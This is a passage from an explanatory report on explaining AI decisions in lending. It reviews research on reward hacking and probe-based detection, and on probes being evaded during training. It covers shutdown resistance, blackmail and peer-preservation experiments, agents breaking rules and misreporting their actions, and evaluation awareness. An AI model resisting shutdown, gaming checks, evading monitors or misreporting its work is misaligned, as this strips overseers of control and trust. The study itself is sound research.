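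The researchers needed to know which solutions really used the leak, so they replaced the correct leaked answer with a wrong one. If the model succeeded with the correct leak and failed with the wrong one, they counted the original solution as a hack. They measured detection by the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged solutions that were hacks, with recall $R$, the share of hacks that the method flagged:

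$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On programming tasks with a similar leak, the fingerprints scored around 80%. An earlier method, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give the answer, scored 60%. A language model that read the reasoning scored 10%. The fingerprints worked less well once more than 90% of solutions were hacks, because the sorting program tends to form groups of similar size. The method is therefore most useful early in training.

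A fingerprint can show that a solution resembles known shortcuts, but not why the model took one. Replacing the leaked answer is a better way to explain a single solution, because it directly tests whether the model's answer depended on the leak. Fingerprints help to find the solutions worth testing this way.

Activations can also give a warning before the shortcut becomes common. Beigi and colleagues showed their models the same solutions at each stage of training and asked whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it and why. The models first became better at recognising correct solutions, then at predicting which solutions the tests would accept, and then at explaining how to exploit the tests. These improvements came before hacking became frequent, and the scores predicted which versions would hack later. When the researchers removed the directions corresponding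 to these abilities from the activations, the models hacked less and kept most of their coding ability.

This is good evidence that knowing how a test differs from the intended task helps a model exploit the difference. But an honest programmer also needs to know what a test misses, so a high score on these questions justifies watching a model more closely but doesn't prove that it is inclined to cheat.

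### Penalising the warning sign

If a probe can detect a shortcut, a developer might use it to train the shortcut away. Fel and colleagues tried this in November 2026 on the number puzzles with the forbidden file. They took a direction in the activations that indicated hacking and measured how strongly each run moved along it. They then subtracted this from the reward:

$$r'=r-\lambda s$$

Here $s$ is how far a run's score lies above or below the average for runs on the same puzzle, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With every version of the penalty, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and it eventually solved 96–98% of puzzles without opening it. A penalty based on a random direction had no such effect, and discarding the runs that opened the file worked in only one of three attempts.

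The effect carried over to chess puzzles, which the models had not trained on and which came with a forbidden solution file. The original model opened that file in 30% of runs. After ordinary training on the number puzzles, it opened the file in 99% of runs, and after training with a penalty, it did so in at most 0.4%.

However, the target behind the 96–98% figure was always the lowest number in the range, so a model could earn full marks by learning this pattern. The researchers count that as honest because it breaks no rule, but a developer who wanted the model to search for a solution might well call it another shortcut. The penalty would not remove this shortcut, because it only works on behaviour that its signal measures.

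The original probe's accuracy after training depended on how training applied the penalty. In one version, the penalty affected only which actions became more likely. In another, training could also adjust the activations directly to lower the probe's score, so the model could reduce the penalty without changing what it did. In that version, the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. It stayed at 87–90% in the versions that prevented this.

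A newly trained probe reached 97–98% in every version, so the information had moved within the activations rather than disappeared. To measure this, the researchers showed the trained models transcripts from the original model, because those still contained plenty of hacking. A developer could train a new probe only if it had labelled examples of the shortcut, and it would have none for a shortcut that nobody had noticed. When a developer cites a probe that detects no shortcuts as evidence that its model takes none, an auditor should ask whether the developer trained the model against that probe and whether a newly trained probe gives the same result.

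### Why training might favour reward-seeking

These experiments measure tendencies after they have formed. A theory of which tendencies training favours could help developers prevent them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked the framework on several training set-ups and models.

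The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. As a simplified example, suppose a developer trains a model on a million practice runs, split evenly between kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward and be reinforced in 100,000 runs if there are 10 kinds, but in only 1,000 runs if there are 1,000 kinds. The strategy of working out what the grader checks can earn reward in all million runs in either case, so more variety gives it an advantage over narrower tricks.

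*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a separate toy model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety in training lets it dominate by the end. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

Developers often deal with a narrow shortcut by adding training tasks on which it fails. That should work against a habit such as always completing a certain field. If the prediction is right, though, a reward-seeking model would adapt to the new graders and keep earning high scores, and the added variety might even strengthen its tendency to seek reward. The rise across o3's training is consistent with this, but that experiment didn't vary the range of tasks, so it can't confirm the prediction.

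### How much the lender can explain

The lender can establish from its log that the model took the shortcut in the woman's file, and it can test some of the causes. It could rewrite the instruction to state that the form doesn't replace the bank statements, then run her application a hundred times with each wording. If the model skips the statements in 60 runs with the old wording and 2 with the new one, the unclear instruction was a large part of the cause.

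If rewording makes little difference, the lender could vary how the instructions describe the check. In one version, the lender would tell the model that the software compares the field with the log, and in the other, that it checks only whether the field contains "yes". A model that opens the statements only under the first version is responding to what it expects the software to check. Even this doesn't prove reward-seeking, since the model might take the stricter check as a sign that the lender cares more about the statements.

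It is harder for the lender to establish from outside that the model took the shortcut out of a habit learned in training. Failing to find the other causes isn't enough. The lender would need the developer to look for training tasks that rewarded completed fields regardless of the work behind them. Without that search, an accurate report would describe what the model did, the conditions that made it more or less likely, and the number of runs, but would not claim a motive.

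A developer can explain a tendency better than a single act, because it can compare many runs, several stages of training and copies of the model with opposite beliefs. It might find that later versions increasingly follow the grader on tasks like these, and identify which part of the training caused this. But the finding would apply only to the versions and kinds of task the developer tested, and it wouldn't settle why the model acted as it did in a particular run. The late version of o3 broke its promise in 9% of runs even when it had learned that the grader favoured honesty, so following the grader's preferences doesn't explain every broken promise.

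The loan officer doesn't have to wait for any of this. The recommendation depended on a check that the model never made, so someone should open the woman's bank statements and assess her application again.

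## Explaining behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal

Suppose the loan officer decides to review the applicant's bank statements herself and tells the lender's system to stop work on the file. The model finishes its assessment anyway and sends the applicant a refusal. The log shows that the model received the officer's message, and a manager wants to know whether the system has started to resist the staff.

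An investigator has at least three explanations to consider. The model may have pursued an aim of its own, such as staying in operation. It may have had two conflicting instructions, to complete every file and to stop work on this one, with no indication of which took priority. Or it may have acted out a role, since its training text surely includes stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. As UK AISI points out, behaviour that looks worrying often has a benign explanation, such as conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding. Developers cannot always answer such questions either. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why one of its agents falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring.

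Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is best explained by a goal that it represents and pursues. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why behaviour alone is a poor guide to it. An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and an agent with a different goal may behave well while doing so serves that goal.

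### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results when the investigator changes the situation. If the instructions were ambiguous, the model should stop once the investigator rewrites them so that an officer's stop order overrides everything else. If the model was playing a role, the behaviour should depend on dramatic cues and fade when the setting looks like ordinary office work. If the model had an aim of its own, the behaviour should persist through both changes, appear in unrelated tasks, and disappear when it no longer serves the aim.

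Test designers can easily build one of the rival explanations into a test accidentally. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, recommend making the user's intent clear, avoiding hints that push the model towards the behaviour, and keeping the setting realistic. In one flawed test, a model had to report on every file in a folder. One file contained a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of the model, telling the model to leave that file out of the report to avoid being retrained. A model that leaves the file out may be protecting itself or simply following the note.

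An unclear purpose can also make a model appear to pursue a goal. DeepSeek R1 learned from a document that if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test, it would have some of its abilities removed instead of being deployed. It scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could score nearly 100%. This looked like self-preservation, but in its chain of thought the model had often concluded that the user wanted a low score. When the document made the purpose clearer, the rate of low scores fell to 4.2%, close to the model's normal error rate. For OpenAI's o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero. Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion fully explained the low scores. Confusion probably explains most of them, but the revised documents also made the consequences less prominent, so the models may have paid less attention to those consequences.

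Several motives can also operate at once. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, an open model, to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model raised concerns in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered this to 35%, and the rate approached zero only after the researchers also removed several other possible reasons for concern. Changing the country to Sweden made a difference only once the stronger reasons were gone. The reason with the largest effect was not the one the model cited most often.

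### Models that kept working past a shutdown notice

The best-known case is an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the main results. The researchers had thirteen leading models solve mathematics problems, which each model requested one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

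Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told the models to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. An instruction that shutdown should take priority over any other instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

Thorstad doubts that this supports predictions that future systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The experiment covered a single task in which nobody could come to harm, and once the instructions were clearer, most of the remaining resistance came from one model. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because people don't always tell a system that it must allow itself to be stopped, and without that instruction the three models resisted almost every time.

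### Clarifying which instruction comes first

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, running each version 1,000 times. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down. This criterion is stricter than Palisade's, because a model that looked around first and then complied counted as non-compliant.

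| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying comes before all other instructions, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

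When the model failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish its task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real puzzle. This reasoning, too, suggests that the model was partly unsure which instruction took priority and partly treating the situation as a game.

The clearer wording also worked on o3 and on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Thorstad notes that it completely removed the resistance in all three models, even when the prompt mentioned replacement by a more capable system. If the models had a strong drive to survive, that prompt should have been the most likely to reveal it.

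However, the new wording both ranked the instructions and explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the earlier non-compliance therefore came from misunderstanding the procedure. Palisade's own clarifications did not remove the resistance completely, and they worked less well in the DeepMind team's version of the test. The team concluded that the models' behaviour depended too much on wording for this experiment to reveal a mild preference for survival, but it did not conclude that the models had no such preference.

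### A narrow form of self-preservation

Critics replied that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. Being shut down would prevent a model from finishing a set of mathematics problems, so it has an incentive to avoid shutdown, and the same is true of almost any task. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that capable agents will tend to try to stay in operation and acquire resources whatever their final goal, because both help with so many different goals. On this view, the clearer prompt strengthened the incentive to comply but did not remove the incentive to resist. Developers cannot write an explicit instruction against every harmful action that might help with a task.

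A member of the team replied by distinguishing narrow from general self-preservation. Narrow self-preservation is avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt a task the model has been told to do. General self-preservation is a tendency, acquired in training, for the model to preserve itself across tasks, whatever its instructions. The narrow kind, combined with a tendency to follow instructions, explains every result in the experiment, so the experiment is not evidence of the general kind.

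The critics answered that the distinction matters little for safety, since a model that forms the goal of avoiding shutdown anew in each session is about as dangerous as one that always has that goal. The team member disagreed, because if a model's goals come from its instructions, people can also instruct it to put human control first. The team had already acknowledged that its wording was not a general remedy.

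The two sides agree on what the models did and disagree mainly about how well instructions will control more capable ones. This experiment can't settle that disagreement. For an incident report, the narrow explanation is better because it accounts for the behaviour and suggests a remedy. But "the model was confused" would be too mild, since a model that keeps working after a stop notice to finish its task is pursuing a goal, even if a person gave it that goal.

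### Changing one factor at a time

If models take forbidden actions because these help with a task, they should do so less often when the actions don't help. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this with seven realistic office tasks. In one, an agent had to stop a budget shortfall from slowing a cloud service. The agent could reduce the service's use of resources, request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval.

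The researchers ran each task in eight versions on ten models, with three repetitions, for 1,680 runs in total. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. The published differences imply that 18 of the 86 came from versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so the rate of rule-breaking was closer to 4%.

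| Change | Effect on how often agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The approved route no longer works | +15.7 percentage points |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| The task is described as critical | 0.0 |
| A permitted shortcut no longer helps | −7.6 |

The last row is the best evidence that usefulness matters, because permission was the same on both sides of the comparison. The zero for critical tasks counts against a simple role-play explanation, since dramatic language should encourage a model that is acting out a story. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also read the transcripts and found no evidence of coherent planning against the users. In 74 of the 83 cases where the transcript supported the automatic score, the agent had tried the approved route first.

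Some agents misreported what they had done. One described an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department, and another changed certain controls and then reported that it had left them alone. The researchers do not treat these inaccurate reports as proof of deliberate deception, because the transcripts don't show why the agents wrote them.

### Protecting another model

Models sometimes resist shutdown even when they have no assigned task for it to interrupt. In one experiment, Anthropic gave models fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Many threatened to expose the affair. Most still did so when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and told them that the model replacing them had the same goals. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes, including a tendency towards self-preservation, bad reasoning about the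 company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that earlier findings of this kind came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without such language, scheming for self-preservation nearly disappeared. This made the narrow explanation look stronger, but another result soon complicated it.

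*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested whether a model would protect another model. In a fictional AI company, the tested model had to assess a second model's work or manage the files that contained it. Doing either task properly would lead to the second model's shutdown. The prompts included no instruction to prevent the shutdown, and Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that they didn't stress the importance of the assigned task either. The tested model learned from documents about its past dealings with the second model.

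All eight models tested protected another model in some way, such as by inflating its scores, interfering with its shutdown or copying it to another server. Rates reached 99% when the other model had cooperated well with the tested model, and were lower when it had not. Unlike the others, Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and called the shutdown unethical. Models also protected themselves more when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, interfered with its own shutdown in 31% of trials with another model present and 1% without one.

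Narrow self-preservation doesn't explain well why the model protected the other model, because its task was to assess that model accurately and protecting it got in the way. Unclear priorities don't explain it well either, since nobody had asked the model to protect the other one. The researchers list four remaining explanations and don't know which is right: role-play, imitation of patterns in the training text, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real preference for preserving models.

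Role-play is a plausible explanation. A fictional company and documents about a trusted partner facing deletion are close to the kind of hint that Gerson and Aditya warn against. The researchers repeated one scenario with software that companies really use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the other model. This made the tools more realistic but did not change the story. A better test would replace the second model with an ordinary program with an equally friendly history. If the tested model protected the program too, loyalty to other AI models would be the wrong explanation.

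### Comparing actions with an internal map

In all these experiments, researchers inferred a goal from behaviour. In a study published in February 2026, Arghal and colleagues also looked at what a model represented internally. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square on small grids. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time, and the researchers could calculate the best moves exactly.

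The model chose well on easy grids and less well on larger ones with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model seemed to respond to the task rather than to a familiar layout. It always succeeded when it had to fetch a key to open a door. But when there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in games. An observer who saw only those runs might have concluded that its goal was to collect keys.

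The researchers then trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations before it began to reason. The best type of probe was correct about 70% of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but it was much worse at finding walls.

The decoded map helped to explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this map. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, so the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. Overall, slightly more of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid (about 87%) than on the decoded map.

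A second decoder tried to predict the model's next ten moves from a single set of activations. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned, and 66.5% using activations from after it had finished. Its best result for getting all of the first five moves right was 7.3%, using activations from before the reasoning. That is low, but higher than the roughly 0.1% ($0.25^5$) expected from guessing, so the activations contained some information about a plan several moves ahead.

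There is much less evidence that the model used the map the probes found. Replacing activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere changed the model's moves only when done in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Changing one layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect.

The study shows that an investigator can sometimes distinguish a model that has lost track of its goal from one that is pursuing it using wrong information. But the researchers chose the goal, stated it in the prompt and knew the best route to it. In open-ended work, nobody can calculate the best action or list every goal that a probe should look for. If the lender's model ignores a stop order, investigators have no grid to compare its activations with. The study also doesn't show whether a model has goals that nobody gave it, because the researchers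 examined only the assigned goal.

### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. It complicates the evidence both for and against the pursuit of a goal. A model may behave well because it suspects a safety test, or it may resist a shutdown because it thinks the notice is a puzzle. In either case, it may behave differently in real use.

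Aditya and Gerson distinguish knowing what a test measures from only noticing that a situation seems artificial. A model that doesn't know what a test measures has no clear way to adjust its answers. In the experiment with the investor email, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it wrote that it might be in a test. A mention of testing is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a result.

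Models can also recognise a test without writing about it. To measure this in Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to translate the activations at 50 random tokens of each response into text. A grader then checked every translation for signs that the model had recognised the test. A single sign was enough to flag the transcript.

Anthropic reports that this flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, in which the model never mentioned its suspicion. It also flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. In a blackmail test like the one with the supervisor, the model declined to blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, but a translation read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The model's good behaviour in that test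 is therefore weaker evidence of how it would act in a real office.

Nobody can check these rates against what the model really believed, because a belief can't be observed directly. Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem, since the question may prompt it to notice clues that it had missed, and it may not answer honestly. The researchers instead checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction in three situations:

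- They compared tests with real use, and the measure was usually higher on tests.
- They strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, and the measure rose or fell on all six tests they tried.
- They made test questions more realistic, which, as described earlier, never raised the measure.

The result from changing the model's representation is the least convincing of these. The researchers added a pattern associated with testing to the activations, and the autoencoder may have described that pattern whether or not it changed what the model believed. The other two comparisons don't have this problem. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that the measure tracks something related to recognising a test.

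The size of the rates means much less. If the grader wrongly flagged one translation in a thousand, independently of the others, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

$$1-(1-0.001)^{50}\approx 4.9\%$$

Checking 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise this to about 18%. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a grader who read what the model wrote, and even where the model had written that it suspected a test, the translations of nearby tokens didn't mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The difference between rates of 26% and 16% may be informative, but a rate of 26% does not mean the model was 26% sure it was being tested.

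### What the investigator can claim

*Model Incrimination* proposes a procedure for such cases. The investigator reads the chain of thought for possible motives, then changes the situation to test them. Because nobody knows the true motive, the investigator relies on agreement between independent experiments. Using this procedure, the researchers found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, took shortcuts because it tended to prefer less effort. They found no sign that it knew it was going against the user's wishes, but flaws in the tests made them less confident of this.

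The lender can investigate the file that the model refused to drop in the same way, by replaying the case a hundred times in a copy of the system that cannot send letters. Suppose the model tries to send the refusal letter in 70 runs under the original instructions, and in none when the instructions give priority to an officer's stop order. The investigator can then report that the model put finishing the file ahead of the order because its instructions didn't rank the two. If the model still continued in 40 runs under the clearer instructions, ambiguity would not fully explain its behaviour. The investigator could then check whether the model also ignores orders that don't interrupt its work, and whether anything in the set-up suggested that the case was a test or fiction.

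A claim that the model wanted to keep itself running would need much more evidence. The behaviour would have to recur across unrelated tasks with clear instructions and no dramatic cues, and changing an internal representation of that aim would have to change the behaviour. No experiment described here meets that standard. The peer preservation results come closest to showing an aim that nobody assigned, but their cause is unknown. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that some current models will work around a rule or a stop notice when this helps them finish a task.

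The investigator should be equally careful about assuring the manager that the system has no aims of its own, because tests this sensitive to wording could easily miss a mild preference. The lender can fix the immediate problem without settling that question. Once an officer stops a file, the software should block anything sent from it, whatever the model does.

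## Deciding what explanation to require and accept

Regulators have to decide what lenders must explain even though researchers cannot yet fully explain a language model's recommendations. They could restrict which models lenders use, limit what a complex model may do, demand records of the whole system, check its results, or make developers disclose more. Regulators can combine these measures, but each costs money and leaves gaps.

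### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining complex models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can follow, such as a lender's scorecard that adds points for income and deducts them for missed payments. She reasoned that an explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputed that simple models have to be less accurate, at least when the data come in meaningful columns.

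*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) cites research in which banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough, but valued being able to understand them mainly because it helped their staff improve them. An applicant may still be unable to understand a formula that a statistician can follow.

A scorecard also can't read a letter, but the lender could have the language model copy facts from the letter into a form, such as the dates of the employment gap and the reason for it. An officer would check those facts, and a scorecard would then produce the recommendation. The applicant's informal English could affect the result only if the model misread informal letters more often, which the lender can test. For a loan that depends mostly on a few figures, it would be hard to find a better arrangement. Rudin's position is weaker where the task is to write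 or interpret text, because no scorecard can do that.

### Accepting complex models with limits on their use

*Managing explanations* (2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, makes the opposite case. It gives its authors' views rather than the bank's. It argues that regulators may have to accept some loss of explainability in return for better performance. A more accurate model could help banks manage risk and serve customers, provided that they assess the risks properly and add safeguards.

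For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, the paper suggests allowing complex ones only for certain kinds of risk, or setting an output floor. If a standard formula gives 100 million euros and the floor is 70%, the bank must hold at least 70 million whatever its model calculates. The floor limits the damage from a bad model without requiring anyone to understand the model.

A refused applicant gets no such protection. The bank benefits from the better performance, but she is the one harmed by a wrong refusal. A comparable limit in lending would restrict what the model can do to her. For example, the model could recommend approval, but every refusal would need a reason that an officer can establish without it.

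Safeguards should also increase with risk, so someone must decide how risky each use is. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose four tiers in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, based on the consequences of failure. They put managing financial accounts in the second-highest tier and writing drafts for a person to review in the lowest. A lender might claim the lowest tier because its model only drafts a recommendation for a loan officer. Regulators should therefore look at what happens to the applicant when the draft is wrong and the officer signs it anyway.

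### Recording the whole system

Syed and colleagues give an unauditable loan decision as an example of a high-severity failure, though the severity rating is their own judgement. The remedy is a log of the model version, the instructions, every document the model received, every tool it called, its output, what the officer did and what the lender sent.

Of all the requirements, keeping a log probably gives the most benefit for the effort. A log can show that a credit record belongs to someone else, or that the model never opened the bank statements, and using it requires no theory of how the model works. It can't show why the model recommended refusal, because it would record the informal letter and the recommendation but not whether one led to the other. The lender still needs the log to investigate why, because it can't change one detail of an application and rerun it without the original.

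### Checking results and relying on reviewers

A regulator could also ignore how the model works and check whether its results are accurate and fair. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of an applicant's religion this way, and their result holds whatever the internal mechanism was. But a test for the effect of religion doesn't detect a bias against informal English, and a model whose results are good on average can still make a bad decision about one person.

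Officers are supposed to catch those decisions. Górski describes how Dutch authorities relied on opaque risk assessments in childcare benefit cases, which contributed to discrimination against families. The only explanation available was that the "computer said so". In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that AI agents need more than a human in the loop. They describe three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it as it works. An officer who receives only a finished recommendation can do little more than audit it.

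A regulator that relies on human review should therefore ask for evidence that the review works. The lender could mix 50 deliberately wrong recommendations into the officers' ordinary files and block any letters that result. If officers catch 10 of the 50, review stops about a fifth of such errors. If the model is wrong in 4% of cases, about 3.2% of decisions would still be wrong.

### Making developers disclose more

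Davies and Bearman chose their five proposed disclosures about chains of thought from 21 candidates, scoring each on qualities such as how informative it is and whether outsiders can verify it. They argue that publishing these disclosures would reveal a decline in monitorability before monitoring fails. It would also reassure each developer that its competitors are making the same sacrifices to keep their models monitorable.

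Davies and Bearman's own best example counts against relying on disclosure alone. OpenAI drew a lot of criticism when it disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, but it released the model anyway. They acknowledge that reputational pressure may not be enough.

Outsiders also need to be able to trust the figures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that no mechanism exists to confirm with confidence that AI companies' safety claims are accurate. It proposes that independent auditors get deep access to non-public information and keep checking as systems change. A verified figure could not explain an individual refusal, but the lender could use it to decide how much weight to give the model's reasoning in a file.

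### When an explanation satisfies the law but fails the applicant

Legal scholars have also criticised technical explanations. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, which found that most research meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars several technical explanations and could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The scholars' attitudes ranged from sceptical to optimistic.

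Deciding what explanation to require is difficult partly because different areas of law have different requirements. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanations from several areas, including data protection, fiduciary duties and product liability. A single explanation is unlikely to meet all of these requirements.

Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because a company can formally comply while giving the consumer nothing she can use. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that its model gives income half the weight overall, even though her credit history decided her case. Górski notes that an Amsterdam appeal court required companies to disclose only general weights like this, though the EU's Court of Justice has since asked for more.

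Górski thinks lenders should instead give a justification that sets out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that leads from them to the decision. Judges don't have to provide a record of their brain activity, but they must give reasons. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't just report that the expert decided, and Górski thinks the same should apply to a bank that relies on a model.

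This would be a real improvement for the applicant, but it creates a new risk. "Repayments too high for income" is a respectable justification, and it could completely hide the effect of the woman's English. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and a persuasive argument written afterwards may not describe that procedure.

Two checks would reduce the risk. The lender can remove the suspected influence and test whether the decision stays the same. It can also look at how it treated other applicants. If it refuses her for exceeding a limit of 40% of income but approved 30 of the last 100 applicants between 40% and 42%, the limit doesn't explain why it treated her differently from those 30.

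A justification that passes both checks can still be wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues separate two meanings of a correct decision. A lender approves an applicant with information $x$ if

$$p(x)>\tau$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that someone with that information will repay and $\tau$ is the lender's threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, refusing an applicant whose probability is 0.94 follows the lender's rule correctly. Yet she would very probably have repaid, and if so the refusal misjudged her. A letter can therefore truthfully say that she fell below the lender's threshold, but not that she would have failed to repay.

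*From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports interviews with eight European experts about the AI Act, held between December 2024 and March 2025. Several feared that vague requirements would lead companies to adopt superficial explanations just to comply. They wanted clearer standards, rules for particular sectors, and sandboxes, where companies can test their approach under a regulator's supervision. Two had the impression that making models easier to interpret often makes them less accurate, but they did not base this on measurements.

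The researchers approached 50 people. Eight took part, and only one of them was a legal expert. The interviews help identify problems but give little evidence of how common those problems are.

### Interpretability in a bank

Banks would be a good place to find out whether research on models' internal workings has practical value. In *Beyond the black box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), researchers at Barclays, apply this research to language models in finance, which shows that people in the industry take these methods seriously. Whether a bank should pay for them depends on whether they improve a decision.

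Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare a method with simpler alternatives, name the audience for a finding, and carry out, in a realistic setting, the action the finding makes possible. This is a demanding standard. They report that at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who criticised them as not actionable enough. They also cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often worked better than interpretability methods for changing a model's behaviour.

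Suppose informal wording raises refusals by 50 percentage points. The bank could remove the direction for informal writing from the model's activations, or have software rewrite every letter in plain English before the model reads it. If both reduce the effect to 5 points, the bank should rewrite the letters, which is simpler and doesn't require access to the model's weights. Interpretability would be much more useful if it uncovered an influence that nobody had thought to test for.

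### Whether a rule will outlast today's methods

A regulation may stay in force for a decade, while the models it covers change every few months. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for UK AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines how well current methods of overseeing AI will continue to work. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities. The report concludes that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode without intervention.

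The report identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. For example, models may stop reasoning in readable text, or recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Methods that examine a model's internals are promising, but Taylor and colleagues don't consider them mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. When they call an outcome likely, they mean it has a 55–75% chance of happening before AI research is fully automated, an estimate based on expert judgement rather than measured rates.

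UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the experts disagreed on important points, including whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace today's models and whether monitoring a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm. It also says that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems, so the finding is a reason to expect change rather than to abandon those techniques now.

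A law that accepted the model's written reasoning as the explanation would therefore become less useful over time. Testing the model by changing an application and rerunning it should remain useful for longer, because it works whether or not anyone can read the reasoning. A real application with a reworded letter also gives the model few clues that it is being tested.

But even this method works only if the same model can be run twice. Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems may go on updating their weights between sessions, or store memories in a form people can't easily read. The system that refused the woman in December might then no longer exist when she complains in January. A system that stored its earlier cases might also detect a hundred nearly identical applications. In a post about the report, Taylor lists logging and reproducibility among the neglected areas of oversight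 research.

Regulators can allow for this by writing the law around what a lender must be able to show, and leaving the methods to guidance that they update. On the present evidence, a lender could reasonably have to:

- keep complete logs, and a working copy of the model version, for as long as an applicant can complain;
- show that the reasons it gives are enough to support the decision;
- report which other influences it tested, with the number of runs;
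- repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

The guidance would need worked examples for each sector, or it would encourage the box-ticking that the interviewed experts feared. More companies will soon need such guidance. Colorado re-enacted its AI law in May 2026, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the law will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

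### The finished loan file

Suppose the lender has corrected the woman's file by opening her bank statements, removing the false claim about her branch and using her own credit record. It then runs five versions of her application a hundred times each on the same version of the model. The results in this example are invented.

| Version of the application | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
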